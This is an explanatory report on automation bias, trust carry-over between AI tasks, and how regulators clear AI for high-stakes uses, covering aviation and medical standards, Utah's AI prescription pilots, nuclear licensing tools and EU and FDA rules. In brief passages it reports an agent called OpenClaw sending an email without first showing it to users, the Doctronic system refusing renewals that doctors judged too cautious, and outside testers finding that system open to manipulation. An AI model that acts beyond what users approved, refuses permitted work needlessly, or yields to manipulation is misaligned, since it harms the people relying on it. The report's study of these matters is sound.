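Makers of aircraft and medical devices already work under standards that require more checking where an error could do more harm. Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C, a standard from 2011, as a way to show that aircraft software is fit to fly. It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have. Software that can't affect safety has no objectives to meet, while software whose failure could cause a crash has 71, and for 30 of those someone other than the author must do the checking. IEC 62304, an international standard for medical device software, uses three classes, defined by whether a failure could cause no injury, a minor injury, or a serious injury or death.

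Both standards are older than AI coding assistants, and they apply no matter who or what wrote the code. Under DO-178C, developers of critical software have to trace the code to written requirements and test it against them. At the highest level, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose a plane's thrust reversers should open only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. The developers need to test the code with both conditions true, with only the wheels on the ground, and with only the lever pulled. If an AI tool added an unrequested third condition, these tests would not fully exercise it, and the developers would have to explain why it was there.

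Developers can't skip these checks just because a tool is usually right. DO-330, a companion standard, covers tools that replace a required check. The developer must either verify what the tool produces or qualify the tool, which means showing that it can be relied on for that job. Companies have qualified conventional code generators, which turn the same design into the same code every time. A language model would be much harder to qualify because it can give different answers to the same request and its maker may replace it within months, so checking its code is more practical.

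This limits how much time AI can save. Suppose, with invented figures, that writing the code takes 20% of the hours on a critical flight system, and requirements, testing and documentation take the other 80%. An agent that halves the writing time saves only 10% of the total. Developers would then be tempted to use AI for the other 80% as well. If the same model interprets the requirements, writes the code and writes the tests, it can make the same mistake in all three, and the tests will pass. A second copy of the model checking the first would not provide the independence that the 30 objectives are meant to ensure.

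## Experiments on whether trust carries over between tasks, 2010 to 2026

Aviation standards require developers to show that a tool is reliable for the particular job it will do. Most people have no such procedure, and may judge a tool by how well it did its last job, or even by how well a different tool did. Psychologists began testing whether people do this with simple machines, years before a single chatbot could correct grammar, plan a holiday and answer questions about medicines.

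### Distrust spreads from one tool to another

Keller and Rice (2010), in *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids*, asked whether people judge each automated aid on its own record. When a perfectly reliable aid worked beside an unreliable one, people tended to treat the two as a unit and trusted the reliable aid less. Psychologists call this system-wide trust. With component-specific trust, a person would keep relying on the reliable aid and check only the unreliable one.

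The tasks in these experiments were simple but busy. Keller and Rice, in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people steer a simulated drone while monitoring two gauges, each with its own aid. Steering may have left people too little attention to keep track of each aid separately, and a test with two aids shows little about a cockpit with dozens. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, still considered it unresolved whether trust carries over. They gave the example of a driver who may or may not lose trust in a car's other automatic systems after its adaptive cruise control fails.

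Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, looked for the same effect with prediction algorithms. According to Biswas and colleagues, people who had worked with several algorithms, one of which had done badly, were less willing to use the others, even unrelated ones. This seems to be partly because they lost faith in what humans and algorithms could achieve together. Biswas and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Manoli and others, in which people who saw one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of AI systems in general. People who saw a human do the same generalised their distrust less to other humans.

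Carry-over can therefore make people too cautious as well as too trusting. A clerk who has seen an AI scribe make up a medicine might start double-checking a search tool whose mistakes do almost no harm, and the checking could take up all the time the tool saves. This loss is easy to overlook because people don't file incident reports when they stop using a good tool.

### One AI, three tasks

Biswas and colleagues tested whether trust carries over between tasks within a single AI tool. They recruited 240 American adults online and gave them an AI assistant to help judge whether a sentence was grammatical, plan a one-day trip, and answer questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

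Each person was given ten questions per task, and the order of the tasks varied from person to person. For each question, they chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer, the correct answer and, if they had given one, their own. After that, they estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time. Good performance could earn them a bonus of up to £3.

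When people finished one task with different ratings of the AI, 30% to 40% of the difference carried over to the next task. For example, if one person finished the first task believing the AI was right 80% of the time and another believed it was right 40% of the time, their estimates for the same new task would start 12 to 16 points apart, such as at 67% and 53%, before either had seen the AI attempt it.

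They also learned slowly once the new task began. The researchers compared people's estimates with Bayes' rule, which gives the mathematically correct way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. In their version, the ideal change in belief after the t-th answer is

(outcome − current belief) / (n + t)

where the outcome is 100 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and n is the number of past answers that the person's starting belief is worth. To estimate n, the researchers asked people beforehand what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong answer. Someone who starts at 60 with an n of 9 should drop by 6 points if the first answer is wrong. On average people moved about half as far as the rule required, which would be 3 points here. They were therefore slower to change their minds than their own earlier replies implied.

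Carried-over differences last longer when people learn slowly. Suppose one group starts at 67 and another at 53, both hold those beliefs as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers, and both then watch the AI give the same ten new answers. Ideal learners would halve the gap, from 14 points to 7. People who learned at half the ideal rate would still be 10.5 points apart.

The researchers treat a complete reset between tasks as rational, but it is rational only if success at one task does not predict success at another. A model that is good at one kind of work is often good at others, so a sensible person might well carry some belief across. How much to carry is hard to judge because the abilities of leading systems are "jagged", according to an international review of AI safety research by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026): the systems fail at some simple tasks while succeeding at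 hard ones. The experiment is good evidence that people carry beliefs over, but weaker evidence that they carry over too much.

Personality could also produce the pattern, since a trusting person would rate the AI highly on every task. People who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation started about eight points higher. But the researchers' main analysis used a separate baseline for each person, which removes some of that effect. When they left people's final ratings out of the analysis, the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task still predicted the next starting belief. Personality can't explain that link, because the researchers randomized which task came first.

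Three features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to high-stakes work. It varied how accurate the AI was but not how much a mistake mattered. People had to hand over a question before seeing the AI's answer and could not correct that answer afterwards, so the experiment measured delegation, not the catch rate. They also learned the correct answer after every question. Without such feedback, a belief carried over from another task could last for months.

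### People who treat tasks differently

Other evidence suggests that people do adjust to the task. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science undergraduates used an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday jobs and rated it after each one. On a scale of 1 to 5, their average ratings were:

| Task | Trust | Wish to be asked first | Wish to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
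| Email a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

The email stands out for the students' lower trust in the agent and their stronger wish to be asked. But the agent had sent it without showing it to them first, and all 20 complained about that. They also thought the email was the least successful of the five results. Their lower trust may therefore have been a reaction to what the agent had just done rather than the result of weighing the stakes in advance.

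The researchers considered the assignment check the riskiest task because a student could submit the wrong file for a grade. Yet the students' desire to be asked first was lowest for that task. One likely reason is that the agent only named a file and left the student to submit it.

The students' wish to check the result did not differ significantly between tasks, but a study of 20 people could easily miss a moderate difference. The paper suggests that people may carry over a belief about how competent an agent is but decide again for each task how much freedom to give it, which would reconcile its results with those of Biswas and colleagues.

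### Stakes and saying "I don't know"

Researchers can easily raise the stakes in an experiment with money. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong, so that nobody could explain reliance on it as sensible use of a good tool.

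In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who had the option of consulting the AI declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%.

The later experiments added money for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. One of these, with 843 people, displayed a reminder of the payments beside every question. The table gives its results, with wrong answers calculated as the remainder:

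| Group | Declined to answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payments | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, payments | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, no payments | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI, payments | 8% | 16% | 76% |

The payments made people with AI more careful. They consulted it for about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, declined more often and gave more correct answers. But the change was far too small to prevent a loss. At these rates, the average person with AI would lose 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for someone without it and nothing for someone who declined every question.

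The researchers had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payments on people's willingness to decline questions. They found no sign of this in any of the three experiments that tested it. Payments raised the share of declined questions by six percentage points with AI and nine without, a difference that could be due to chance. People with AI evidently responded to the stakes, but they were much less cautious to begin with.

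People were also far more confident with the AI's help. In another of the experiments, those who received no payments rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it. Whether people had asked for the advice made little difference. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, people declined 1% of questions when they received no payments and 7% when they did.

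A ten-cent payment is a poor substitute for a risk to a patient's health, and few real tools are wrong nearly every time. Most participants had probably used chatbots before and found them right about films more often than not, so some of their trust may have carried over from everyday use, which the experiments did not test. The paid and unpaid groups were also different people, so the results don't show how one person's habits change when the stakes rise.

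### Cognitive surrender

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave use the term cognitive surrender for adopting an AI's judgment as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, which is using a tool such as a calculator to help with one's own reasoning. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes their three experiments, in which 1,372 people tried to solve logic puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Some participants had a chatbot, which they could use or ignore. The researchers had secretly set it to give correct answers to some puzzles and confident wrong answers to others.

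In the first experiment, people working alone solved about 46% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71% when it was correct and 31% when it was incorrect. Once they opened the chat, they followed correct advice more than 90% of the time and incorrect advice about 80% of the time, so they could barely tell the two apart.

Even when people surrender to the chatbot, using it would raise their average score if it were right on more than about 38% of the puzzles, assuming they behaved the same way whatever its accuracy. At 90% accuracy they would solve 67%, far more than they could alone. The chatbot would have to be right more often to help someone who is already good at the task, or when one wrong answer does more harm than several right ones do good. The puzzles tolerated errors, but a habit of surrender learned on them could do harm in a use that does not.

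People with more general trust in technology were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong advice. People who enjoy thinking hard, and those who did well on reasoning tests, were more likely to reject it. The first finding fits the idea that trust carries over, because an attitude people had formed elsewhere predicted whether they followed the advice. It doesn't establish that earlier experience caused them to follow it.

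In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and were told immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the other group. If rejecting wrong advice counts as catching an error, 58% of errors got through in the first group and 80% in the second. If the tool's benefit, the effort of checking and the loss from each missed error stayed the same, the tool could make over a third more errors and still break even. The researchers introduced the bonus and the feedback together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

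### Following people over time

All these experiments lasted minutes, while habits at work take months to form. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over six months. The share who used AI every day rose from 52% to 96%. People relied on it most for difficult problems, where their confidence that they could prove an answer correct declined.

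The participants also attempted four maths problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem with several constraints. The share who answered correctly fell from 95% on the easiest to 81%, 67% and 48% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, the share who believed their answer was correct was about 35 percentage points higher than the share who were right.

These results are consistent with people using AI most where they are least able to check it, but they can't show that anyone's checking got worse. The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, some people dropped out while others joined, and there was no comparison group. The first three success rates correspond to whole numbers of people out of 21 and the last to a whole number out of 23, so the researchers may have been comparing different groups. It might also be healthy for people to become less sure that they can prove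 an answer, if that leads them to ask for help.

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) compared trust in AI at two levels of stakes. The 364 participants imagined that they were either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Most saw the AI misclassify one image out of 14. Trust depended on how serious the mistake was and when it came, and the order of the AI's results mattered especially in the lower-risk setting. The study did not directly test whether trust carries over, because it used different people at each level instead of following the same people from low stakes to high.

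None of these experiments followed people from months of low-stakes use to high-stakes use and counted the errors they caught. The experiment in which students used the OpenClaw agent came closest, since each student did tasks with different stakes, but in a single 45-minute session with invented documents. The researchers recorded what the students wanted but not which mistakes they found.

A hospital could run the missing experiment fairly cheaply. It could ask two groups of clerks to approve the same AI summaries for patients' records, with the same errors planted in them. One group would have spent months using the tool's summaries to find letters, and the other would never have used the tool. The experienced clerks would catch fewer errors if their low-stakes habits carried over, and more if practice had taught them where the tool fails. The comparison would be most convincing if the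 hospital had chosen at random who got the tool first.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors know more than the participants in most of these experiments and are used to taking responsibility for decisions. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise several randomised trials in which doctors had help from AI. In a 2024 trial led by Goh, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. In a trial published in 2025, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer. A 2026 trial led by Everett found that AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

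Those trials measured the average effect of AI, which can hide the harm from wrong advice, as it did with the students' flight aid in Skitka's experiment. To measure that harm, researchers have to supply wrong advice on purpose.

According to Bokov and colleagues, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases in 2023 with recommendations from a systematically biased AI, and the clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate. Showing them a visual explanation of the AI's reasoning did not solve the problem. That same year, Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

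An older meta-analysis gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. It found that wrong advice from decision-support software made an incorrect clinical judgment 26% more likely (cited in Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026, *Stuck on Suggestions*). Most of that software followed fixed rules or read heart tracings. A fluent language model may be more persuasive, but it may also be easier to question because a doctor can ask it for evidence.

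### Pathologists and the 25% line

Rosbach and colleagues also ran their own experiment with 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests are unreliable if the sample contains too few tumour cells. For direct DNA sequencing, the threshold is 25%. If a pathologist wrongly places a sample above the threshold, the test may miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

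Each expert judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each one. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit. The researchers used a real AI, which made real mistakes because they had trained it on only one of the three image collections.

With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But the AI did not clearly help them get on the right side of the 25% cutoff. In 67 of the 560 readings with AI, an expert crossed the cutoff to agree with the AI, and was right to do so in 29 cases and wrong in 38. A laboratory that looked only at the average error would have concluded that the AI was helping, even though the decisions that depended on the estimates might have been getting worse.

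The study's automation bias rate of about 7% is the 38 wrong switches divided by all 560 readings, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. It therefore doesn't mean that experts caught 93% of the AI's errors. If the AI had been wrong on five of the 20 images, or 140 readings, the experts would have switched to its wrong answer in 27% of those readings. The rate would be higher still if the researchers counted only readings where the expert had first been right.

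The rate may also include switches that the AI did not cause. Estimates of this kind vary a lot, and an expert who judged an image at 24% might say 27% two weeks later without any advice. The study had no comparison group that judged the images twice without AI, which would have shown how often that happens. The same problem affects the 29 right switches.

The experts made 19 wrong switches both with and without the countdown, but time pressure made the mistakes larger. In those cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 19 points without the countdown and 28 with it. The experts also moved further towards the AI's figure under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it), the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

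More experienced experts relied on the AI less. By the study's estimate, someone with over 15 years' experience would score about 0.18 lower on that scale than someone with under five. The AI raised experts' confidence overall, and those who felt more confident in their answers with the AI relied on it more. A pathologist's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether an AI-assisted reading needs a second look.

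### Whether experts do better on their own work

Some researchers think laboratory studies exaggerate automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed studies of people who made decisions with AI and counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not. Of those that found it, five used online workers who had no stake in the task, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used experts but gave them unfamiliar work. The three that gave experts a realistic task found much weaker evidence of bias. These add up to ten studies, so the review must have counted at least one of them twice. All four studies that did not find bias had experts doing work like their own.

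Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants accepted the AI's advice because they had no reason to review it properly. An online worker earns more by finishing quickly, while a doctor cares about getting the diagnosis right. The bonus experiments partly support this explanation. People rejected more wrong advice when accuracy earned them a bonus, but they still followed most of the wrong advice.

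Another possible explanation is that experts know enough to compare the AI's answer with their own, while online workers often don't. If motivation matters more than knowledge, people should become more careful without being prompted when a tool moves into serious work. If knowledge matters more, they will be careful only where they already know the subject. For example, a nurse who doesn't know Armenian will not get better at judging an AI's Armenian translation because a patient's health depends on it.

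The review's pattern is also less secure than it looks, because it rests on about 13 studies that differ in many other ways, including task difficulty and data type. Experts are hard to recruit, so a small study of them may find no bias simply because it has too few participants. Only 12 of the 41 papers in the review tested a system on the specialists it was meant for. In studies that did test specialists on familiar work, the very experienced radiologists shown wrong mammogram ratings were right less than half the time, and Rosbach's pathologists still moved their estimates about halfway towards the AI's figure.

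Results from online workers seem likely to overstate how often experts follow bad advice on their own subject. But they don't justify assuming that experts are safe from this mistake, especially at the end of a long shift.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when its recommendation comes first. When people form their own view and then use the AI to test it, they tend to use it more appropriately and decide more accurately. In Everett's trial, however, doctors improved whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. That result is an average, so the order could still matter when the AI is wrong.

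Deciding before seeing the AI's answer takes away most of the time that AI saves. Suppose, with invented figures, that a task takes ten minutes by hand, or two minutes if the person only checks an AI's draft. Doing the task first and then comparing the two versions takes 11 minutes, nine more than checking alone. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time and deciding first raises the catch rate from 50% to 90%, it prevents one error in every 50 tasks, at 450 extra minutes of work per error. That is far too much work to prevent a mistake in finding a letter, but little to prevent a fatal dose. Since the organisation in this example would no longer save any time, it would also have to be sure that a person with AI did better than the same person alone.

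A bonus for accuracy takes less time but can discourage people from using a tool that works. In the film experiments, people with money at stake consulted the AI less, which helped them because the AI was nearly always wrong. With an AI that was nearly always right, the same reluctance would have lowered their scores. Feedback could help people tell a reliable AI from an unreliable one, but somebody must already know the right answer. An employer could give feedback on a sample of cases that specialists had already settled, although staff might learn to recognise those cases.

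Explanations have had mixed results. Ziadeh and Knoche describe studies in which evidence against a recommendation led people to consider it for longer, and others in which such evidence only made the work more tiring. In one study, a short description of a model's training and known weaknesses reduced automation bias, but in others similar information had no effect. Explanations also failed to protect the clinicians in Jabbour's study, so an organisation would need to test its own explanations alongside wrong advice before relying on them as a safeguard.

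Giving people more time might make their mistakes smaller without making them rarer. Rosbach's pathologists made just as many wrong switches without the countdown, but their estimates were not as far off. More time would help where small errors are harmless. It would help less with a strict cut-off such as the 25% line, where a laboratory may make the same decision whether an estimate is wrong by two points or by twenty.

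To reduce carry-over, Biswas and colleagues propose that an assistant display its accuracy separately for each kind of task, so that a good record in answering questions about pictures would not make people trust its grammar. They did not test the idea. Someone would also have to measure the assistant's accuracy on each task, using cases like the ones people would bring, before they began to rely on it.

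## How a use is cleared to move into costly decisions, 2024 to 2026

A surgery's clerks might use an AI tool to find letters 10,000 times without trouble, but nobody would have checked the doses in its summaries. Before letting the tool write diagnoses and medicines into patients' records, their manager needs evidence from outputs checked for the errors that matter there.

### How much a clean record proves

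Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to judge a record with no errors in it. If a tool has an error rate of p and its errors are independent, the chance that n outputs are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, called the 95% upper bound on the error rate.

After 300 checked outputs without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below the 0.08% limit from the first worked example takes about 3,750 outputs without an error. At 4.5 minutes each, checking them would take one person seven working weeks. A surgery could hardly spare that time, but a supplier with hundreds of customers could. If one error turns up in n checked outputs, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 4.7/n, which is 1.6% for 300 outputs.

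The rule works only if the outputs resemble those of the new use. A translation tool's clean record in Spanish doesn't show how well it translates Armenian. The outputs also have to be independent. For example, 300 summaries of letters from one clinic, all with the same layout, may amount to only a few different tests.

A clean record means little until someone has measured what share of errors the checker catches. If the checker catches only a share d, the upper bound on the error rate after n apparently clean outputs becomes 3/(dn). Someone who catches half the errors would need 7,500 apparently clean outputs to show a rate below 0.08%. Anthropic's paid testers refused a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time. At that catch rate, 300 apparently clean outputs would be compatible with an error rate above 7%.

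### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system handles prescription renewal requests. The system belongs to Doctronic, whose chatbot answers medical questions and offers video visits with doctors. A 2024 state law lets officials temporarily waive rules so that companies can test AI under supervision. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the pilot's terms.

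Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, relied on evidence from a different use. In a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, co-written by the company's founders, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and the researchers found no hallucinations. Finding none in 500 consultations is compatible with a rate of up to 0.6%, by the rule of three. The study tested choosing treatments for new complaints, not deciding whether someone who has taken a blood thinner for two years should have another 90 days' supply.

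To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the label or bottle. The system compares the photograph with the patient's latest prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription network. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests, and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to change a dose or start a new drug.

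The agreement allowed 192 drugs and excluded controlled substances. The list includes vitamins, melatonin, antidepressants, diabetes drugs and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. Renewing melatonin by mistake does little harm, but renewing a blood thinner for someone who has started to bleed could kill them, and wrongly refusing one could leave a patient unprotected against a stroke. The state has since removed one drug from the list, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical board.

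Doctors' review becomes lighter over three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each one afterwards. After that, doctors review a sample of 5% to 10% each month.

If doctors found no errors in the first phase, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or 0.24% if they found none in the second phase either. These limits are for all 192 drugs together. Five of the drugs prevent clots, so if the first 250 patients were spread evenly over the list, only six or seven would be taking one of them. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported a stricter rule, that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. For the nine classes on the list, that would be 2,250 prescriptions, but the agreement mentions only 250 patients.

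The last phase could miss rare errors for a long time. If the system issued 10,000 renewals a month and ten were dangerous, a 5% sample would have a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample a 65% chance. Even if the sample included one, the reviewer would still have to recognise the mistake.

The agreement lists the measures Doctronic must report for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but doesn't set figures that Doctronic must reach. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since asked companies, in its *Regulatory Relief Process*, to publish the results that led to each new phase and to compare the AI's disagreements with doctors to doctors' disagreements with one another.

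### What the Utah results can show

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement too late, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's suspension. The state refused because doctors were still reviewing every decision. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce promises that the second phase will begin only after the first has proved consistently safe.

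Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, and gives results from the first five. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. In total, at least one doctor approved 97% of the renewals the AI recommended.

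The second review apparently covered only the renewals that the first doctor had questioned, so it could only raise the figure. If second doctors had also reviewed the approved renewals and objected to 9% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 83% of all renewals. According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, which is a fairer comparison.

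Even that comparison measures how often reviewers agreed with the AI, which doesn't establish that the AI was right. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask a patient about signs of bleeding, the reviewer would have seen a history that didn't mention bleeding. Reviewers may also have accepted some recommendations because of automation bias, and nobody has reported testing for this by planting wrong ones. The state has arranged an independent evaluation.

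Doctors considered 31% of the AI's refusals too cautious, and a founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. If the AI approved all of those cases, its approval rate would rise from 72% to about 81%. But its earlier record of approvals would not cover these cases, because it had previously refused requests of that kind.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Those results came from the AI and a reviewing doctor working together, but in later phases no doctor checks the AI's work before the patient gets the drug. Outside testers had also found the system vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, although the office thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of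 benefits.

It is also unclear who would bear the loss from an error. Utah agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI authorised. Patients can still sue Doctronic, but TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford University, in a commentary, found the contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries. According to the state's slides, changes to the terms have since clarified liability.

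Utah has meanwhile approved a harder task, deciding on a treatment instead of continuing one. Since September 2026, Nolla Health's app has been able to issue first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot's three stages. The error rates in the table assume that doctors review every case in the first two stages and find no errors.

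| | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors review before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 500 patients |
| Doctors then review a sample | Monthly | Weekly |
| Highest likely error rate after the first stage | 1.2% | 3% |
| Highest likely error rate after the second stage | 0.24% | 0.5% |

Nolla's shorter test is defensible because a mistake would usually do less harm than a mistake with a blood thinner, so a higher error rate is tolerable. The app offers only creams and other treatments for the skin, doesn't cover severe acne, and has to choose from treatments that doctors approved in advance. By the same reasoning, Doctronic's blood thinners should have had a longer test than its vitamins.

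### From document search to safety reports in nuclear power

Nuclear operators also began with a use that tolerates errors. In November 2024 Pacific Gas and Electric announced that Diablo Canyon, California's last working nuclear plant, would use a generative AI tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon to search its records. An engineer who asks about a pump gets documents to read, so a wrong result wastes a few minutes. A missing result is more serious, because the engineer may conclude that the record doesn't exist.

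In July 2025 Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, announced a tool for drafting the engineering and safety reports that companies need for construction permits and operating licences. This tool came from a different supplier than the search tool at Diablo Canyon, so a good record there would not show that it was reliable. Drafting also carries a different risk from search, because the engineer receives new text instead of the original document. That text might give the coolant temperature of an older reactor instead of the one being licensed, and nothing in the wording would reveal the mistake.

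The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires applicants' information to be complete and accurate in all material respects, whether a person or a machine drafted it. The commission's 2023 strategic plan for AI ranks uses by their level of autonomy, from offering insights to operating without human control. Drafting ranks low because people still make the decisions, although an error in a safety report could affect a reactor for decades.

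Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, two safety engineers who criticised these plans for the AI Now Institute in 2025, argue that licensing involves more than producing documents. Engineers discover hazards by working through the analysis, and a generated report could look complete even if nobody had done that work. A reviewer checking the text for mistakes could then miss a hazard that nobody had thought of.

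Much of the writing in a reactor application is repetitive. NuScale's application for approval of its small reactor design ran to about 12,000 pages. If a tool reliably copied site descriptions and equipment lists, engineers could spend more time on the analysis, and Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff would still review the application. How many errors the staff caught would depend partly on how much time they had, and a presidential order of May 2025 required the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Applicants could test their own checking by putting wrong values into drafts and counting how many their engineers find.

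### How rules divide assistance from decisions

The EU's AI Act lists sensitive areas, such as recruitment, asylum and the courts, in which AI systems normally count as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm because, for instance, it performs only a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, or prepares material for a person's assessment. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people. The Act's examples of exempt work include sorting incoming documents, detecting duplicates, indexing, searching and translating.

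The exempt uses are mostly the error-tolerant ones in which AI spread first, but they are not always harmless. A caseworker who reads an asylum seeker's papers in translation cannot tell if the software has changed a date. If the supplier classes the translation as preparatory work, it doesn't have to meet the requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act to make overseers aware of automation bias, which covers only high-risk systems. The supplier must still document why it considers the system not high-risk.

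The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

American law exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. The software must not analyse medical images, and it must let professionals review the basis for each recommendation so that they do not "rely primarily" on it. In January 2026 guidance, the FDA relaxed its reading of this law. Software may now give a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate, whereas the FDA previously expected a list of options. The FDA still doubts that clinicians making urgent decisions have time to review the reasoning.

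The Utah pilots fit this exemption poorly. The exemption covers advice to professionals, but Doctronic's system is meant eventually to act without a professional, and Nolla's app analyses photographs of patients' faces. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewal pilot.

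The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, uses a finer scale that divides AI into three levels. At level 1, AI assists people by giving them better information or suggesting what to do. At level 2, people and AI work as a team, and the AI can take some decisions and actions under human direction or by agreement. At level 3, it decides and acts largely by itself. The rules that EASA proposed in November 2025 cover the first two levels. Developers also have to consider how serious a failure would be, so a level 1 tool can still face strict requirements.

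### When reliance changes but the tool does not

All these rules depend heavily on what a tool is for. A regulator can read a maker's statement of purpose before anyone uses the product, and it would be unfair to hold makers responsible for every way people might misuse it. But people can come to rely more on a tool even when its purpose, software and instructions stay the same.

A recruitment office might use AI to summarise job applications. At first, staff read every application and use the summaries to keep track of them. A year later, they open only the applications whose summaries look promising. The summaries would then determine who gets considered, although the supplier has changed nothing and can still describe them as preparatory. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the supplier's duties, but nobody in this office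 decided to give the system a new purpose.

The other rules have the same gap. The FDA can check whether software shows its reasoning, but not whether doctors read it. A pilot who follows every suggestion from a level 1 tool is in practice letting the tool decide, as some pilots did with automated warnings in the simulator experiments. British regulators treat scribes as administrative tools because they assume doctors review the notes.

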